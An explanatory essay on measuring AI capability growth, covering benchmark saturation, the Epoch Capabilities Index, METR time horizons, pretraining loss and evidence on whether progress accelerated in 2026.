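Developers usually report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Such a score can't rise steadily for long, even if the model's ability does. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a standard formula from test theory for the chance $p$ of a correct answer:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

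Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question and $a$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability rises by the same amount each year, $p$ follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 percent.

The table shows a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, taken by models whose ability rises by 14 points a year.

| Year | Ability | Score | Gain in score |
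|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 2% | |
| 1 | 134 | 23% | 21 points |
| 2 | 148 | 83% | 60 points |
| 3 | 162 | 99% | 16 points |

The odds of a correct answer, $p/(1-p)$, grow exponentially, by a factor of about 16 every year, but someone who saw only the scores would report a breakthrough in the second year and a slowdown in the third.

Most AI benchmarks "saturate" within years or even months, meaning that models reach nearly perfect scores, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Saturation also doesn't mean that the models have mastered the skill being tested. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of a reading comprehension test on which language models beat people by 2018, when they were still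 useless for most tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues put models and benchmarks on a single scale, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Suppose model A scores 50 percent on a medium test, while model B scores 90 percent on it and 50 percent on a hard test that nobody has given to A. If both tests have a slope of 0.2, the medium test puts B 11 points above A. The hard test must be 11 points harder than the medium one, so A would probably score about 10 percent on it. With many models and benchmarks, a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores.

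The method doesn't assume anything about how ability changes over time, so a straight line in the index is a finding. The patent survey by Singh and colleagues, by contrast, assumed exponential trends.

The size of a point is a convention, however, set by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and 150 to GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI. Like a chess rating, the index has no true zero, so a model at 174 is not 16 percent more capable than GPT-5. A one-point gain multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a factor that is fixed within each benchmark but differs between benchmarks.

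In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release in November, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. That was above the trend and beat the previous record of 169. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later.

A line that starts at GPT-5's release in August 2025 and rises by 14 points a year reaches about 168 in November 2026, so Claude Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the line. The average pace between the two models was 19 points a year. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and a different starting model would give a different pace.

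The index also becomes less precise as models approach perfect scores. On the hypothetical test, one percentage point corresponds to 0.2 points of ability near 50 percent, but about 2.5 points near 98 percent, so a few badly written questions could shift a top model by months of apparent progress. Epoch needs a steady supply of hard benchmarks to avoid this.

### How METR measures a time horizon

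METR, a nonprofit, produced the time horizons that Kwa and colleagues reported in 2025. The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with Moore's law because investors and researchers study the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading.

The measurement begins with a large set of tasks, mostly in software. The easiest are 66 single steps that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds, and at the hard end are research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR measures or estimates how long skilled people need for each task, then has the AI model attempt them all. Finally, it fits a curve for the model's chance of success on a task that takes people a time $t$:

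$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

The chance of success is exactly 50 percent when $t = h$, so $h$ is the time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. This is the test-theory formula again, with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty.

In episode 47 of the AXRP podcast (2026), METR's David Rein discusses what it means for Claude Opus 4.5 to have a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The figure doesn't mean that the model works for nearly five hours or that it can replace an employee for a morning.

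Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons for several leading models. The doubling times below follow from them.

| From | To | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (4 minutes) | o1, December 2024 (40 minutes) | 10-fold | 6 months |
| o1, December 2024 (40 minutes) | GPT-5, August 2025 (3 hours) | 4.5-fold | 4 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 (3 hours) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (12 hours) | 4-fold | 3 months |

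From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 4.7 months, compared with seven months in the original study. The table seems to show superexponential growth, but its last row is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Even if the figure for GPT-5 were exact, the doubling time since that model could be from 1.3 to 8 months.

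The interval is so wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few failures to show where its limit was. The next jump was even harder to measure. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, puts the horizon of Anthropic's later Claude Mythos at about 16 hours and accepts that it had basically solved METR's tasks at the 50 percent level. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities were getting harder to measure. The metric has no upper limit, but it can still saturate because the tasks used to estimate it only go up to a certain difficulty.

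### Criticisms of the time horizon

Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. If $\beta$ is 0.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 percent has one of about 2.4 hours at 80 percent and less than four minutes at 99 percent. That is a good reason not to read the chart as a list of jobs a model can do. But if the steepness of the curve stays the same, all three horizons double at the same pace. The objection then applies to the level of ability and leaves the growth rate unchanged. (Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time at 80 percent as at 50.)

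The choice of tasks is a more serious problem for estimating the growth rate. Lee points out that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while real work often depends on other people and has changing goals. Companies can train models most easily on problems with checkable answers. If models improve faster on such problems than on real work, the chart will overstate the overall pace of progress.

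METR itself has found such a gap. According to its *Notes*, software maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes written by recent AI agents that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. This finding covers only one period, so it can't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

### Converting index points into hours

The index and the time horizon can describe the same progress with different curves. Suppose each ECI point multiplies the time horizon by a constant factor $m$. If the index starts at $I_0$ and rises by $s$ points a year, then

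$$I = I_0+st \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = H_0\,m^{st}$$

The index grows linearly and the horizon exponentially, with a doubling time of $\ln 2/(s\ln m)$ years.

Two OpenAI models give a rough value for $m$. On Anthropic's own version of the index, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149, and their horizons were about 40 and 110 minutes. The score rose 6.5 points while the horizon doubled about 1.5 times, or about 4.5 points per doubling. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles about every four months, which agrees with the table above. With a gain of 19 points a year, it would double in less than three months.

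Both descriptions are correct, as with chess ratings and odds. Two analysts would disagree about the facts only if one thought the index was curving upward, which would mean the time horizon was growing faster than exponentially.

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI progress was steady or accelerating. It used an index of mathematics tests, an index of scores on WeirdML (a set of machine learning tasks), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and the ECI. It fitted eight curves to each series, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and checked how well each curve, when fitted only to earlier data, predicted known results six months ahead.

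On three of the four metrics, the best forecasts came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, rather than from a single straight line. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so growth on that metric was exponential both before and after the shift to reasoning models, but with a much shorter doubling time afterwards.

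These results are good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but they don't show that it kept speeding up. A fit with two straight lines has only one change of pace, much like the two-piece exponentials that Nagy and colleagues fitted to older technology. Several continuously accelerating curves forecast almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch could not identify a precise growth rate.

The three metrics also don't provide independent confirmation, because all of them rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies concentrated their training. On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the scores best. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not specifically trained them for those conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before the reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

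### Pretraining loss

A third measure doesn't use tasks at all. Companies first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), and afterwards use methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to improve its use of what it has learned. Pretraining loss measures the quality of the predictions. If the model gives probability $p_k$ to the word or piece of a word that actually comes next, its loss over $N$ pieces is

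$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ln p_k$$

A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely options each time, and a loss of 0.76 to choosing among 2.1.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed that the whole industry use the measure, partly so that companies could agree on limits to the speed of development. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics.

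*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes METR's analysis of the 13 published models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. A drop as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the old pace but about six months at the new one.

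The acceleration is more surprising than it looks, because researchers normally expect the fall to slow down. They have found that loss tends to depend on the amount of computing $C$ used in training, roughly as

$$L = E+kC^{-\alpha}$$

where $E$ is the part of the text that no model could predict and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If computing grows exponentially, the avoidable loss, $L-E$, shrinks by a constant percentage each year. The yearly fall in $L$ therefore gets smaller. A sevenfold increase requires a large change in spending or in methods.

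Nobody knows the value of the floor, $E$, which makes equal steps in loss hard to compare. If $E$ were 0.6, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 and a fall half as large, from 0.80 to 0.76, would each remove a fifth of the avoidable loss. Allowing for the floor would make the 2026 acceleration look larger.

There are other reasons to doubt the sevenfold figure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact, and that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI had changed how it splits text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress and made the early trend look too flat. The change alone couldn't explain a sharp fall two years later. METR's second line is also based on less than a year of models.

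The stronger reason for caution is that pretraining loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Mowshowitz points out. In that time, the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose about 90-fold, from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Pretraining loss reflected almost none of that progress, so the ratio between its old and new rates of improvement can't be the ratio for AI as a whole.

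Kaplan (2026) makes the same point with individual models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI. Lorica (2026) highlights the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report from IT之家, gives more of Kaplan's figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
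|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which equals about a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was the best of the four models at predicting text but scored well below o3.

### Computing or algorithms?

Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of recent progress in AI, although Kurzweil's forecasts depended mainly on it. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves every 4.6 months. By comparison, Coyle and Hampton's figures for graphics chips from 2015 to 2022 imply that a dollar bought about 1.2 times as much computation each year.

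Companies have increased their computing power both by using cheaper chips and by spending much more. Kaplan nevertheless wrote that the recent growth in capabilities had come mostly from algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Public estimates had typically been too high, so outsiders had probably overestimated how much computing contributed. Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test new methods.

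The two causes are difficult to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of $10^{20}$ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of $10^{25}$. The design would look like a minor improvement in tests on small models and like a breakthrough on a large one, though part of the larger gain would come from the additional computing.

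This affects forecasts of further acceleration. If better algorithms help only in ever larger training runs, progress will slow when spending on computing slows. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, because he guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. He asks the companies to publish the data needed to check this.

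OpenAI attributed its 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. It also said that AI had made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. Pachocki thought AI could conceivably make many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027. That would be the feedback from old tools to new ones that Kurzweil described, but by OpenAI's account it was not yet the main cause of the acceleration.

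### Reliability and real work

High scores can hide frequent mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions were built from ones that some model had previously got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When the test required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average was 86 percent. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

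Small differences in reliability matter most in long tasks. If a job has $n$ steps, each with an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of a fatal mistake, the model finishes it with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If any mistake ruins a task, a model with a 1 percent error rate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with a 0.1 percent error rate has an even chance of completing about 690. If the error rate halves at regular intervals, the number of steps doubles at the same intervals. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this is only a rough explanation of why time horizons might grow exponentially while accuracy appears to stall.

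*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks. When Epoch's staff graded the work against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. The two roughly tie on the ECI, so a single index can miss a large difference in performance. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

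Both studies describe abilities in one month, so neither can show a growth rate. Naam examines growth in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI uses AI internally. He argues that the length of real tasks AI completed with 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

This is the most direct evidence against reading METR's chart as a forecast of useful work. It covers only four months, though, and employees may give better models harder and vaguer tasks, so the measured horizon could rise slowly even if the models improve quickly. Repeating a fixed set of messy tasks with every new model would prevent changes in the tasks from distorting the trend.

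### Did progress accelerate again in 2026?

People who argue that progress is steady agree that reasoning models raised the pace in 2024, but think nothing comparable has happened since. They attribute recent leaps mostly to noise and the occasional large model. Marcus cites an earlier graph by Naam in which Claude Mythos, whose time horizon caused alarm, is not far from the trend on the ECI. The fall in pretraining loss could also mean that OpenAI improved pretraining after several years of getting most of its gains elsewhere. If progress only moved from one stage of training to another, the loss would fall much faster without a similar speedup in overall ability.

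Some evidence for acceleration also comes from unpublished models. METR had unusual access to Anthropic to study its AI research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speedup.

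Anthropic's scores for public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. According to Mowshowitz, the internal models don't fit that pattern, and adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph with different subsets of the models and suspected a jump as well as a change of slope. In one fit, the new slope is 1.63 times the old one. The size of the estimated acceleration therefore depends considerably on which models are included, though all these estimates are above 1.

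On the public index, the pace from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 was 19 points a year, about 1.4 times Epoch's trend of 14 and close to the bottom of METR's range. Pretraining loss also fell faster, and unlike the other measures, it doesn't depend on which benchmarks researchers choose. Together, these results make some acceleration in 2026 more likely than not, but a doubling of the overall pace is much less certain, and nothing here supports a sevenfold increase.

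Another year of data should help show whether progress is steady or accelerating. The ECI would rise from 174 in November 2026 to 188 a year later at the trend of 14 points a year, or to 202 at twice that pace. The 14-point gap between those forecasts is more than twice the amount by which Claude Fable 5.2 exceeded the line drawn from GPT-5.
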